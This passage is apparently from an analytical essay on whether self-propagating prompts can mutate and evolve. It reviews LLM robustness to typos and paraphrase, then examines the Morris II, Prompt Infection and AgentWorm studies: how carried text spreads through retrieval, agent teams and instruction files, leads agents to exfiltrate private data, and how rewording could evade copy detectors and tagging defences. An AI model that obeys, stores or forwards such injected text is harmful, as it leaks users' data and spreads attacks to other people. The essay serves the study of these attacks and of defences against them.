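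*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) comes closest in design to mutating a working replicator, because the researchers added typos to questions that each model had already answered correctly. The typos affected between 1 and 16 tokens. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but still lost some. Larger models are also vulnerable to typos in Korean. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), errors in the letters that make up a syllable did more harm than deleted spaces, even in two much larger models.

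These figures apply to accidental errors. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* also describes a search for the most damaging typos, which found small sets that flipped a second model's confident decisions. Ordinary copying errors would rarely produce such combinations.

Format changes leave every word in place, yet they caused the largest differences in the older studies. The 76-point and 30-point differences both came from prompts with worked examples, where the model has to continue a pattern. A carried text that states what to do without examples may depend less on layout, although Mizrahi and colleagues found large effects in plain instructions too. One model's accuracy rose from 4% to 65% when a colon replaced the full stop at the end.

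The same layout can suit one model and not another. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks, with five kinds of formatting instructions around the question. Across 140,000 replies, the models differed sharply in how much the format affected them. Sclar and colleagues found that the layouts that worked well for one model correlated only weakly with those that worked well for another. A change could therefore be neutral in one carrier and harmful in another.

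Careful rewording is often harmless. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested this with 285 questions about which of two things to protect first. Gemini 3.8 Flash was told to reword them while keeping every object, number and option, and two other models checked the results. The 262 rewrites that remained caused no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models.

Looser paraphrasing has more effect. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and five model-written paraphrases of each. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six wordings for 70% to 85% of the questions. But accuracy was usually lower on the paraphrases, including for 28 of the 34 models on one large benchmark.

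The range of 70% to 85% could be too high, because a model that always picks the same option looks perfectly consistent. Six of the models may have done this, since they all scored about 24%. The range could also be too low, because some paraphrases may have changed the question. Lunardi and colleagues did not check theirs by hand. When Mizrahi and colleagues checked their own machine-made rewordings, about 90% were correct for one benchmark and 84% for another. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that accuracy may also have dropped because the models had memorised the original questions in training, but the link they found with the age of the benchmark was not statistically significant.

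Larger models usually cope better with rewording, though *RoParQ* (2025) still finds gaps between paraphrases of the same question. For agents, the effect of rewording also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that most leading models lost little accuracy on rephrased instructions in τ-bench, where only a narrow set of actions is valid. On GAIA, where an agent may have to plan its own web searches, rephrasing caused pronounced drops for several models. The researchers attribute this to slight misreadings at the start, which can send the agent down a different path and grow worse with every step. By this reasoning, a carried text that asks for one simple action should tolerate more rewording than one that sets out a long plan.

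A model should respond differently when a rewording changes what an instruction means. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested 46 models on groups of near-identical prompts that asked for slightly different things, and the models often failed at least one prompt in a group. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) edited logic problems so that the right answer changed. On one set of problems, every model family except Qwen tended to give the original answer in more than 10% of cases. On a second set, mainly the weaker models did this, and larger models did it less.

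This fallback can cancel a change that would have given the text a new function, which is a drawback of tolerance that the neutral fraction does not measure.

### Text that works through its meaning and strings that do not

Some prompts have an effect that does not come from their meaning. In 2023, security researchers used automated searches to find strings of characters, many of which look like gibberish, that made models ignore their safety training. These strings depend on the exact sequence of tokens, so small changes disable them. *SmoothLLM* (2023) found that randomly changing a small percentage of the characters often cut the attacks' success rate by more than a factor of ten. With two of the three kinds of change tested, altering 10% of the characters brought the rate below 1%.

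*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) examines defences based on the same weakness. One has a model paraphrase each incoming prompt before the main model reads it. Another splits the text into unusual tokens. The researchers expected the unusual tokens to disrupt optimised strings but do little harm to ordinary text, because models have learned to read the many misspellings and broken words in their training data.

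The same model can be as brittle as a processor or far more tolerant, depending on the text it reads. Nearly every change to an optimised string destroys its effect, as with finished machine code. An ordinary sentence survives rewording because the model can interpret many different wordings the same way. The evolvability barrier would therefore still apply to a carried text that relied on an optimised string. The text could spread by verbatim copying, but a carrier that rewrote it would probably destroy it. A paraphrasing filter would stop it for the same reason, whereas a faithful paraphrase of a plain-language instruction preserves its meaning.

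Webson and Pavlick showed in 2022 that models can perform well even with irrelevant or misleading prompts. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes a search for such prompts in readable, natural language. A readable prompt can therefore work for reasons other than its meaning, and a paraphrase that keeps the meaning may then lose the effect.

### A rough neutral fraction for instructions

The study by Sclar and colleagues is the best basis for estimating the neutral fraction because it includes single changes. For each of the 53 tasks, the researchers sampled 30 changes to one element of the layout, such as a space or a separator. When they counted a reply as correct only if it began with the expected answer, 24% of the changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points. When they instead ranked the answer options by probability, 11% did. If a change of less than 5 points counts as neutral, the neutral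 fraction is 76% by the first method and 89% by the second.

Mutation researchers use the same kind of cut-off. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) defines a mutation as neutral if it changes fitness by less than a chosen tolerance, often based on measurement noise. Five points is a generous tolerance here, but some of the larger changes were improvements. If the sample favoured neither direction, about half of the larger changes raised accuracy, and 88% to 95% of all changes were neutral or beneficial.

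A study by Mizrahi and colleagues allows a rough check. It gives the average effect of each of 22 common small edits on each of 16 models. Of these 352 averages, 234 (about 66%) are changes of less than 5 points in either direction. This percentage is uncertain because each average covers several instructions, so gains and losses can cancel, and because some models did so badly on many instructions that an edit could hardly make them worse.

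The human check by Hua and colleagues covers whole rewordings. They report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 between wordings, a measure of how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If P is the observed agreement between two wordings and C is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Because each answer is judged either right or wrong, C is at least one half. Two wordings therefore disagree on at most (1 − 0.81) × 0.5 of the questions, or about 9.5%, and agree on at least about 90.5%. This agreement includes questions that the model answered wrongly both times.

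| Study | What changed | What counted as neutral | Neutral share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | One element of the layout | Accuracy moves by less than 5 points, with strict matching of the reply | 76% |
| Sclar and colleagues | One element of the layout | Accuracy moves by less than 5 points, with answers ranked by probability | 89% |
| Mizrahi and colleagues | One word or punctuation mark | Average accuracy moves by less than 5 points | about 66% |
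| Hua and colleagues | The whole wording around a question | Same verdict on the question | about 91% or more |

These shares are far above the fractions of a percent for Redcode and the roughly 11% for Sperl's x86 program. In the earlier example with ten errors per copy, about 9% of copies would work at a neutral fraction of 76%, and the replicator would need an elevenfold advantage to persist. At 89%, about a third of copies would work, and it would need a threefold advantage. At the neutral fraction assumed for machine code, it would need a 22,000-fold advantage.

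But the comparison with machine code is loose, and most of the differences make text look more robust. Sperl flipped single bits, and Ofria and colleagues replaced one instruction with another at random. Sclar and colleagues changed whole layout elements, and only to alternatives that a person might write. A fairer test would replace random words with other random words, which none of these studies did. The typo experiments come closer, but they measure accuracy after many errors at once rather than the share of single errors that did no harm.

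A paraphrase is even further from a random mutation, because a model writes it to preserve the meaning and researchers often discard the versions that fail. The high neutral share for rewording therefore reflects the skill of the model that rewrites as well as the tolerance of the model that reads. The figure is still relevant to carriers that copy by rewriting, since they would be skilled rewriters too, but it is weak evidence of how English responds to random damage.

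The models in these studies only had to give the right answer, but a replicator's carrier must act on the text and forward it, often against its safety training and its owner's instructions. If each of these two steps independently survives 89% of changes, both survive only about 79%. None of these studies measured forwarding, and the 79% estimate does not include losses over many successive rewritings.

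### Mostly variation in appearance

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning mostly produces cryptic variation, which is variation in the text that doesn't affect its function. The paraphrases could get past a filter that matches specific wording, but they don't add any new function.

Wording can still affect how often an instruction works, so selection can act on it even when the function stays the same. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested five models on 120 tasks, sorting paraphrases by whether they changed vocabulary, grammar or word forms. The right type of paraphrase could raise a model's performance above its baseline, but the researchers found these improvements by trying many versions and comparing the scores.

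Untargeted rewording may make a prompt that already works well worse more often than it improves it. In a smaller test with four OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues found that the benchmark's original instructions beat the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases. The originals may have done better because people wrote them carefully or because the models had seen them in training.

Small improvements may also be hard to build on. Sclar and colleagues sampled chains of three layouts, each one change away from the last, and measured how often accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did so in 32.4% of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for others, about the one third that random order would produce. On this evidence, a helpful change does not indicate which change to make next, so selection has no gradient to follow. Measurement noise may explain part of this result. The researchers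 used 250 questions per layout, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, which could scramble the order of layouts that perform almost equally well. They tested only layout, and nobody has shown that changes to an instruction's content behave the same way.

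## Two self-propagating prompts of 2024: Morris II and Prompt Infection

In 2024, two groups of researchers wrote prompts that language-model agents followed and passed on. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) presented Morris II, which spreads between e-mail assistants and is named after the Morris worm of 1988. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) presented a prompt that spreads through teams of agents. Both groups ran their prompts only in test settings.

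### Morris II: from mailbox to mailbox

An e-mail assistant writes better drafts if it can draw on its owner's earlier e-mails, so some assistants use retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a database of stored e-mails for those most similar to the task and gives them to the model along with the request for a draft.

Morris II spreads through this database. A user receives an e-mail containing the carried text, and the assistant stores it like any other. Later the user asks for a draft on a related subject, and the search retrieves that e-mail. The model follows the instructions in the carried text, copying the text into the draft and adding private details from the user's other e-mails. When the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it too. The copied unit is a passage of text, the carrier is an assistant with its model and database, and the new host is another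 user's database.

Cohen and colleagues call the worm "zero-click" because nobody has to open a link or an attachment. Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that some of the tested workflows still need someone to send the draft, and that the private details go to other users in the chain, not to the attacker. The e-mail application, not the carried text, determines the recipients. Schneier on Security's March 2024 blog post *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* described the worm as a natural extension of prompt injection.

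### How well Morris II copied and spread

The main tests used real messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron, whose e-mails are a common research dataset. Each employee's mailbox held 100 messages, half received and half sent. The researchers added the infected e-mail to each mailbox and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write 3,000 drafts. A third were new e-mails based on a subject line, a third expanded existing text, and a third were replies.

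A draft could infect a new assistant only if the search retrieved the infected e-mail and the model then copied its text and added private data. When the search supplied 20 e-mails per draft, both happened in about 20% of replies and expanded drafts. The rate was lower for drafts based on a subject line, because the infected e-mail opened with a paragraph about Enron and the subject lines did not mention the company.

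At one new infection for every five drafts, the text keeps spreading if each infected user sends, on average, more than five drafts to people whose assistants are not yet infected. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, reports that each infected client compromised 20 new ones within one to three days. At the earlier rate, that would take about 100 drafts, each to a different person, so the result depends heavily on how much e-mail users are assumed to send.

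Retrieval was the main bottleneck. The researchers put each of five harmless opening paragraphs in front of the same carried text. When the search returned 70% of the mailbox, it found the version that opened with an encyclopedia paragraph about Enron 77.1% of the time, and the version that opened with congratulations only 19.5% of the time. Retrieval also varied with the search method, from 19.9% to 57.1% when the search returned 60% of the mailbox.

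Supplying more e-mails makes the worm's text more likely to be retrieved but can make copying less reliable. In the first version of the paper, from March 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested Gemini Pro and GPT-4 on 50 e-mails from one author's account. With 5 to 15 e-mails supplied, Gemini Pro copied the text every time, but the search retrieved it for only 5% to 10% of incoming messages. With 35 to 50 supplied, retrieval rose to between 65% and 100%, but the share of drafts containing both a full copy and private data fell to 30% or less. The worm spread fastest between these two ranges, with one new infection for every two to five e-mails received.

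In the revised study, the researchers also passed the text through chains of 20 mailboxes, with each draft becoming the infected e-mail for the next assistant. They repeated this for 50 random orders of the employees. They always included the infected e-mail among those the model read, so the chains tested copying but not retrieval. Up to the eleventh hop, more than 90% of drafts contained both a full copy of the text and private data. By the twentieth, the share had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other e-mails the model had to read.

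Cohen and colleagues attribute the decline to randomness in the model's output, but a constant failure rate would not fully explain it. If more than 90% of chains survive 11 hops at a constant rate, each hop loses less than 1% of them, and more than 82% should survive 20. The actual decline is faster, which suggests that something builds up along the chain, perhaps small copying errors or extra text. The researchers don't report what the late copies contained.

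Even the worst decline leaves the text far from the error threshold. A drop from 90% to 40% over nine hops is a loss of about 9% per hop, so the text would persist if each infected assistant sent it to slightly more than 1.1 others on average. The model made a large difference. Success with ten e-mails supplied stayed near 100% over all 20 hops for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

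### Prompt Infection: from agent to agent

The agents in Lee and Tiwari's experiments work together on a single request. The first agent reads an e-mail, a PDF or a web page, and others then act as strategist, summariser, editor and writer. If the document contains the self-propagating prompt, the first agent may include it in its message to the second, which may pass it to the third. Each agent's input serves as the next host, so if the agents have no memory, the infection ends with the task.

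Lee and Tiwari compared this text with a control text that did not replicate, to see what copying contributes. The control made the first agent pass a harmful instruction to the second, but contained no instruction for the second to pass anything on. They tested both texts with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, using 360 pairs of user requests and attack phrases for scams, false content and malicious links, along with a separate data-theft task.

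The benefit of replication depended on how much of the message history each agent could read. When all agents saw the full history, the replicating text's success rate was about 14% higher than the control's with GPT-4o and about three times as high with GPT-3.5. When each agent saw only part of the history, the replicating text succeeded about 20% less often than with the full history, because one agent that failed to pass it on could stop it from spreading further. But the control rarely got past the second agent, so only the replicating text could reach larger teams.

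Data theft was an exception. With three agents and a shared history, the replicating text did better than the control, but with more agents the control did better by an average of about 8%. Lee and Tiwari suggest that having to copy the text makes an already complicated task harder. Copying therefore helps only when the text could not otherwise reach the next agent.

GPT-4o was easier to infect than GPT-3.5. Lee and Tiwari examined why attacks failed and found that GPT-4o had ignored the replicating text in 66% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. They conclude that GPT-4o is better at recognising attacks but more dangerous once compromised, because it carries out the instructions more precisely. The claim about recognition is doubtful, because the percentages appear to be shares of the failed attacks rather than of all attacks. If a model rarely makes mistakes, ignored attacks will make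 up a large share of the failures even if it ignores few attacks overall. The claim about danger has better support, because GPT-4o produced fewer incomplete copies.

Both studies tested only models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have superseded them. More capable models may copy a long passage more accurately but may also be less willing to follow it. Matsuoka cites a US government evaluation in which agents encountered malicious instructions in their working material. DeepSeek R1-0528 tried to send out credentials in 37% of the relevant runs, compared with an average of 4% for the tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 setups. The evaluation did not measure copying, and its models are no longer current either, so the rates from 2024 are a poor guide to how today's assistants would behave.

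### An infection in a simulated town

Lee and Tiwari also ran a simulated town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. Each agent stored memories of its conversations and recalled only the three with the highest combined scores for importance, relevance and recency. The researchers infected one agent at the start by replacing its original instructions.

The text reached everyone after an average of 4.7 turns in a town of 10 agents and 6.3 turns in a town of 20. The reported figures imply about 10.7 turns for a town of 50. The number of turns grew more slowly than the number of agents, as it does for any infection that multiplies. When agents meet in pairs, the number infected can at most double each turn, so 10 agents need at least four turns and 50 need at least six. Lee and Tiwari interpret the pattern as more efficient spread in larger populations, but the town of 50 exceeded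 its minimum by more than the town of 10 did.

The text spread this well only because it contained an addition that raised GPT-4o's average rating of its importance from 1.94 out of 10 to 10. Without the addition, agents soon stopped recalling the text, and the infection died out after about three turns.

This is the closest either study comes to a test of selection. The addition is part of the text that agents copy, so the prompt's descendants inherit it, and it determines whether the prompt spreads or dies out. But the researchers ran the two versions in separate towns instead of letting them compete, and they wrote the addition themselves. The result shows that selection could favor such a variant if one arose, but not that copying would ever produce one.

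The opening paragraphs in Morris II also affected spread, but later copies would not inherit their effect. Under the researchers' definition, the model copies the core of the message and writes new text around it. An opening about Enron helps the search find the first infected e-mail, but its descendants open with whatever the next user is writing about. The chain tests skipped retrieval, so nobody measured how easily the search would find those descendants.

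### Verbatim copies, and no count of changed ones

Both prompts include an instruction to reproduce them word for word. The model generates the copy one token at a time, so it can make errors, but a successful copy is verbatim. The first version of Morris II also had a variant hidden in a picture. In that variant, the model, LLaVA, only had to classify the e-mail as one to forward, and ordinary mail software forwarded the attachment unchanged.

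Cohen and colleagues counted a text copy as successful only if the output contained exactly the same string as the input. They acknowledge that this gives a lower bound, because a modified string might work just as well. The scoring doesn't distinguish those modified strings, which are the most interesting cases for the evolvability barrier, from complete failures.

For example, a copy that kept the request to be copied but lost the order to collect private data would count as a failed replicator by the researchers' measure. It would still be able to replicate, perhaps better than the original because it would be shorter and less conspicuous. In Morris II, the stolen data doesn't help the text spread, so selection would not preserve the order to collect it.

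Prompt Infection has a category for changed copies, "Deformed Infection", which covers attacks where an agent reproduced the text incompletely. This category appears only in the breakdown of failures. The paper would count a deformed copy that still completed the attack as a success, without distinguishing it from an exact copy. Lee and Tiwari therefore give no neutral fraction.

In the first Morris II paper, the sample outputs from Gemini Pro and GPT-4 differ in a few words from the carried text printed alongside them. The researchers probably printed a slightly different version from the one they ran, rather than the text having mutated. Both models' outputs depart from the printed text in the same places, and two models are unlikely to make identical errors independently.

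Neither study reports whether changes were inherited. The Morris II chains could have shown this, since they were long enough and each copy came from the one before. If an assistant altered a word at the fifth hop and the next fifteen assistants preserved the alteration, the change would be heritable. The exact-match score cannot reveal this because it does not trace individual changes. The researchers also do not specify whether they compared each copy with the original text or with the previous copy. A change that persisted would count as a failure at every later hop in the first case, but only once in the second.

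Inheritance does seem likely when changes are small. If an altered text still contains the request for an exact copy and the next model follows it, that model will copy the alteration too. *AgentWorm* later measured how the meaning of such a text deteriorates over several hops, but the two papers of 2024 leave this open. <br>

### Designed updating is not mutation

Both prompts carry material that changes as they spread. In Prompt Infection, the message includes a data field, and each agent adds what it has found before passing the message on. An agent with access to a database might add customer records, which a later agent sends to the attacker. Every copy differs from the one before, and later copies keep the additions.

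This only superficially resembles heritable variation. The designer decided in advance where each agent's additions go and what they contain, and the additions do not change the instructions passed to the next agent. They could affect spread by accident, for instance if a long list made the message harder to copy, but neither study tested this.

Mutation, by contrast, would change the instructions themselves in a way the designer had not specified. An agent might drop a condition, merge two steps or make the copying request more persuasive. The change need not be random, but it must be able to affect what later copies do or how well they spread.

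Cohen and colleagues use the word "morphing" in the first version of their paper, but only the output of the malicious task varies. Each assistant writes out different private details, while the instructions that produced them remain the same. Cohen and colleagues also call the prompts "polymorphic", meaning that an attacker could launch the worm with many different texts, not that the text changes as the worm spreads.

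The text in Prompt Infection contains different tasks for agents with different tools, and an instruction for the last agent not to copy it. The same text can therefore produce different behaviour in different hosts without becoming a new variant.

### What rewording would do to the detector and the worm

Cohen and colleagues built a detector for Morris II called the Virtual Donkey. It compares each draft with every e-mail the model read while writing it, using three standard measures of text overlap. A simple statistical classifier then uses the highest scores to decide whether the draft contains a copied worm. The detector needs no list of known attacks because it looks for copying.

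The detector caught every worm and falsely flagged 1.5% of ordinary drafts when tested on e-mails similar to its training data. The researchers then tested it with other malicious tasks, other ways of getting the model to comply, and a collection of Hillary Clinton's e-mails, and they describe it as robust to all these changes. The table gives results for the version that uses all three measures, first at its standard setting and then at a setting strict enough to catch every worm.

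| Test material | Worms caught, standard setting | False alarms, standard setting | False alarms when every worm is caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| New task: adopt a persona | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| New task: phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| New task: advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| 20 other ways of gaining compliance | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
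| Clinton e-mails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

At the standard setting, the detector performs well on everything except the Clinton e-mails. But in four of the five new tests, catching every worm would require flagging between about half and nearly nine tenths of ordinary drafts.

A few drafts labelled as worms must therefore have had very little overlap with their sources. The researchers gave this label to every draft written with the infected e-mail present, without checking whether it contained a copy. Some of the missed drafts may have contained no worm, and others a reworded one. These drafts would be the first place to look for changed copies, but the researchers don't describe their contents.

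None of the tests had a carrier reword the text. The new tasks and other ways of gaining compliance changed the researchers' input, but the models still copied it closely. Two of the three measures depend on matching word sequences. The third also gives credit for partial matches, so it might catch a light revision. A thorough paraphrase would probably share too few words with its source for any of them to detect it. Cohen and colleagues say they did not test the detector against attacks designed to evade it.

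Rewording could also disable the worm. A plain request to copy a message or list some details would probably still work after a faithful paraphrase, as ordinary prompts often do, but the part that makes the model comply may be easier to break. The test with 20 alternatives is indirect evidence that many phrasings work. The detector flagged 98.8% of the resulting drafts, so nearly all must have contained close copies. However, the researchers chose the 20 by hand from a published collection of known attacks, so the result doesn't show how often accidental changes would work.

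The first version of the paper proposed rephrasing everything a model writes as a defence. For this to work, the new wording would have to differ from the input and no longer produce the same behaviour. A faithful paraphrase meets only the first condition. If the text still worked after paraphrasing, the defence would replace verbatim copying with copying by rewriting, which would give the replicator the variation it had lacked. Combined with the detector, the defence could favour reworded copies, a case of cryptic variation like the damaged CIH virus, but no one has tested this.

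Lee and Tiwari's defence, LLM Tagging, labels every message from an agent so that the next agent can tell it apart from a user's request. A reworded text would carry the same label as an exact copy. On its own, tagging lowered the attack success rate by only 5%. Combined with a method that marks agents' text with a special symbol, it stopped every attack in the test. Combined with a warning against modifying the user's instructions, it reduced the success rate to 3%.

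At first, the marking method alone had also stopped every attack. Lee and Tiwari then revised their text to get around it, and 76% of attacks succeeded. This was breeding rather than evolution, because the designers improved the text themselves in response to the defence. They expect that automated searches could find texts that get past tagging too, in which case a program would do the breeding.

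## AgentWorm (2026): copying by file compared with copying by rewriting

The two 2024 studies left open what happens to a self-propagating text once its wording has changed. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an answer by letting one worm spread in three ways. Two methods sent every new agent to the same unchanged file or web page. In the third, each infected agent rewrote the text for the next. If rewriting damages the text, the rewritten version should fail more often as it gets further from the original.

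### One worm, three ways of spreading

The worm targeted OpenClaw agents. OpenClaw is an open-source program for running a personal agent on one's own computer, and the project counted more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. An OpenClaw agent can talk to people and other agents in group chats. It keeps its standing instructions in plain text files and rereads them at the start of every session. Once the worm's text is in those files, the agent treats it as part of its instructions. Zhang and colleagues ran unmodified OpenClaw agents on a private network with a simulated chat service.

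An infected agent could point a newcomer to a web page containing the text, recommend an add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace that contained it, or put the text in a chat message. Only the chat message involves copying by rewriting, because a model has to generate it each time.

The page and the add-on spread differently from Morris II, which copies its text verbatim. Agents pass on only a link or a name, and each new agent gets the text from the attacker's original. If one agent garbled its stored copy, the next would still read the correct version, so such changes cannot be inherited. The link could mutate, but a link with a wrong character usually leads nowhere, so it is about as brittle as machine code. The attacker can edit the page to change what all later agents read, but that is a deliberate update.

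The main experiment tested a single step from one agent to the next, using every combination of the three ways of spreading, three harmful tasks and five models. Each combination had 50 trials, for 2,250 in all. A trial succeeded if the target stored the text, carried out the harmful task after a restart, and then included the text in its reply to an ordinary message. The success rate was 63% overall, 82% for the add-on, 55% for the rewritten text and 51% for the web page, so over one step rewriting was no worse than sending a link.

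The researchers then ran 30 chains for each way of spreading, ten per task, and followed each for up to five hops. The table compares these chains with the single-step results for Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models. Success per hop is the share of hops that succeeded, counting only chains that had got that far.

| Way of spreading | One step: all three parts succeeded | One step: text passed on | Chains: success per hop | Chains: mean length |
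|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 4.1 |
| Add-on | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 4.8 |
| Rewritten text | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 3.0 |

Zhang and colleagues blame the shorter chains on a gradual loss of meaning. As agents rewrote the text, its claims of authority weakened, so an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer. The directions for changing an agent's files also became vaguer.

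### Does rewording explain the shorter chains?

Zhang and colleagues don't say which model they used for the chains, but their default was Minimax-M2.5. On that model, the rewritten text did better than either alternative in a single step, and the loss appeared only over several hops, so a general reluctance to accept instructions from a chat message cannot explain the short chains.

The web page's success rate seems to have improved from 0.66 in a single step to 0.86 per hop, even though its text never changes, probably because the chains did not require the harmful task. The researchers do not define a successful hop, but the page and the add-on have almost the same success per hop as their single-step rates for passing the text on. By that measure, neither lost anything over the chain, while the rewritten text fell from 0.99 to 0.74. This supports the researchers' explanation better than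 the comparison between methods that they emphasise.

The single-step trials would also have missed much of the damage. The researchers gave the sender the original text, so the target received a copy that had been rewritten only once. They searched for keywords to judge whether the target had stored the text, and checked its reply to judge whether it had passed the text on. A vaguer, less commanding copy could pass both checks and still fail to persuade the next agent, which only a trial with a chain of agents would test.

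The comparison between methods is weaker. Dividing the mean chain length by the success per hop suggests about 120 attempted hops for the rewritten text and 140 for the page. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point gap in success per hop is about 2 to 22 points. The page and the add-on also differ by 10 points, although both deliver unchanged text. Something other than copying must cause that difference, perhaps that agents sometimes decline to fetch an unfamiliar page.

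Other causes could have contributed to the fall from 0.99 to 0.74. In the single-step trials, the sender had up to three attempts of eight conversational turns each, and repeated attempts raised overall success on Minimax-M2.5 from 0.62 to 0.84. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether senders in the chains had as many attempts. A lower limit would probably hurt the rewritten text most, because its exchange included an extra step to check the copy. The researchers set up the first sender themselves, but other agents infected the later ones, which may have made them less reliable.

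AgentWorm gives examples as evidence that meaning deteriorated, but it does not count how often a weakened text came before a failure or how often the chain continued after a text weakened. Giving fresh agents the original text and a text from the fifth hop under identical conditions could have separated the effect of the wording from other causes.

### Short chains in a growing population

The reported averages contain some information about when the failures happened. If every hop succeeds with probability p, and a chain ends at its first failure or after five hops, the mean number of successful hops is

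p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵

If the first hop always succeeds and only the later ones can fail, the mean is

1 + p + p² + p³ + p⁴

| Way of spreading | Success per hop p | Mean if every hop can fail | Mean if the first hop is sure | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 0.86 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Add-on | 0.96 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Rewritten text | 0.74 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If the first hop always succeeded and each later hop succeeded at a constant rate of 0.74, the chains of rewritten text would have the reported length. A first hop that always succeeds is a plausible assumption, since the single-step rate for passing the text on was 0.99. The same numbers would result if the researchers had counted the starting agent as the first link. The file-based chains were also longer than a constant rate would predict, and their text could not deteriorate, so a better first hop in the rewritten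 chains is not in itself a sign that later copies were getting worse.

A gradual decline would fit the reported results about as well. If success starts at 0.99 and loses 15% of its value at every hop, the mean chain length is again 3.0 and the average success per hop is about 0.79. Chance could explain the difference from the reported 0.74. Five hops are therefore too few to distinguish one early loss from continuing decay.

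In a chain, each infected agent has only one opportunity to spread the text, but in a busy group chat it may have several. With five contacts and a success rate of 0.74, each infected agent produces 3.7 new ones on average. A single chain has a 22% chance of completing five hops, but the fifth generation of a group-chat outbreak would contain about 690 infected agents if there were enough uninfected ones to reach. Such an outbreak would have about a one in 800 chance of dying out by bad luck. At a steady 0.74, the text persists if each infected agent tries to infect more than about 1.35 others, so with five contacts, rewriting keeps it well within the error threshold.

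If success kept falling by 15% per hop, the outbreak would still grow at first and reach about 6,000 infected agents in the tenth generation. At the eleventh hop, success would drop below one in five, so an agent with five contacts would infect fewer than one of them on average. The number of infected agents could therefore grow for many generations while the text degraded. In Morris II, the chains ran for 20 hops and did fail faster in their later stages.

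Zhang and colleagues' own growth projection leaves out any decline. It assumes 40,000 agents that each meet five others per cycle, and it gives every transmission the success rate from the single-step trials, however far the text has travelled. Owners clean up a fixed share r of the infected agents in each cycle. With success rate s, the infected share of the population settles at

1 + ln(1 − r) / ln(1 + 5s)

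This gives 95% to 97%, depending on the model, when owners clean up 5% per cycle, and 37% to 58% when they clean up half. Lowering the Minimax-M2.5 rate from 0.84 to 0.74 leaves its result at about 97% with 5% cleanup and reduces it from 58% to 55% with 50% cleanup. A single early loss would therefore have little effect on the projection, but continuing decay would overturn it.

The result could also differ on more resistant models. On Kimi-K2.5, the rewritten text succeeded in only 31% of single-step trials. If that rate fell over several hops by the same proportion as on Minimax-M2.5, where it went from 96% to 74%, it would be about 24%, and five contacts would yield only 1.2 new infections on average. A small further drop would end the outbreak. The researchers expect lower rates outside the laboratory, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and people may notice a strange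 request.

### Preventing changes or surviving them

AgentWorm treats rewording as a fault. After sending the text in a chat message, the infected agent compares the recipient's stored version with its own, word by word, and asks for corrections. The carrier's model thus serves the same function as the error-correcting enzymes that early molecules lacked.

A sender further down the chain can compare the new copy only with its own version, so the check cannot restore what an earlier copy lost. A change that passes the check once becomes the standard for the next copy. The check therefore makes new changes rarer but helps existing ones to be inherited. It also covers only the text that the recipient stores. Some of the lost authority may have come from how the sender introduced the request, which each agent writes anew.

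In all 90 further trials, text that an agent had stored was still in its files after five restarts. The damage therefore most likely happened when agents wrote the text out for others.

All the rewritten chains included the word-by-word check, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test individual design choices separately. The success rate of 0.74 therefore applies to rewriting with correction, and rewriting without it might succeed less often. The rate is also not a neutral fraction, because some copies may have been exact, and the researchers do not report how many changed or how success differed between exact and altered copies.

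AgentWorm (2026) does point out that rewording has an advantage, because a detector looking for an exact string would miss the altered copies. But none of the paper's experiments included such a detector. They measured how much variation harms the worm in an environment where variation never helps it, so the balance could be different where filters remove exact copies.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, took the opposite approach and designed a text to survive rewording. Their May 2026 worm spreads through files that agents consult on a schedule and through messages in shared channels. Before releasing it, they ran an automated search with three language models. One proposed texts, and another summarised or paraphrased them as an agent might. The third judged whether the result would still lead an agent to store it and pass it on, and whether it kept its harmful effect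 and its essential names and markers.

The optimised texts preserved the intention to persist and spread better than ordinary texts did, but compression and paraphrase could still change their exact wording. The worm then completed three-hop chains within each of three agent systems, and another chain across different systems. Zha and Wang count an altered version as a copy if it has the same meaning, whereas copies of Morris II had to match exactly.

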